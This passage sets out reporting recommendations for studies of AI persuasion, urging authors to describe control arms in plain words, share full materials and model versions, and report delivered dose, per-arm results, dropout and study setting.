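Other researchers can reuse a result only if they know what the comparison group did. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations for stroke research, asks authors to describe both the comparison they planned and the one they delivered, along with the local conditions. A paper on AI persuasion should report:

- **The contrast in words.** "Ten minutes with the chatbot raised support by 9 points more than ten minutes of chat about travel" is much more useful than "9 points relative to control".
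- **The reason for the choice.** This includes the main purpose of the study, the comparison arms the researchers rejected and why.
- **The full material.** Readers need the placebo topics, leaflets, human texts, AI instructions and exact model versions. For human persuaders, they also need to know how the researchers recruited, paid and prepared them.
- **What participants actually received.** Words, minutes and factual claims should appear separately for each arm, since the planned amounts may differ from the real ones.
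- **Results for every arm.** With the average, standard deviation and number of people before and after, others can calculate any contrast or ratio. Anonymised individual data would also let them adjust for differences between audiences.
- **Dropout by arm and stage.** People who leave before the chat starts are a different problem from people who leave because of it.
- **The date and setting.** Authors should say what participants could otherwise have read or used at the time, and whether that already included AI.
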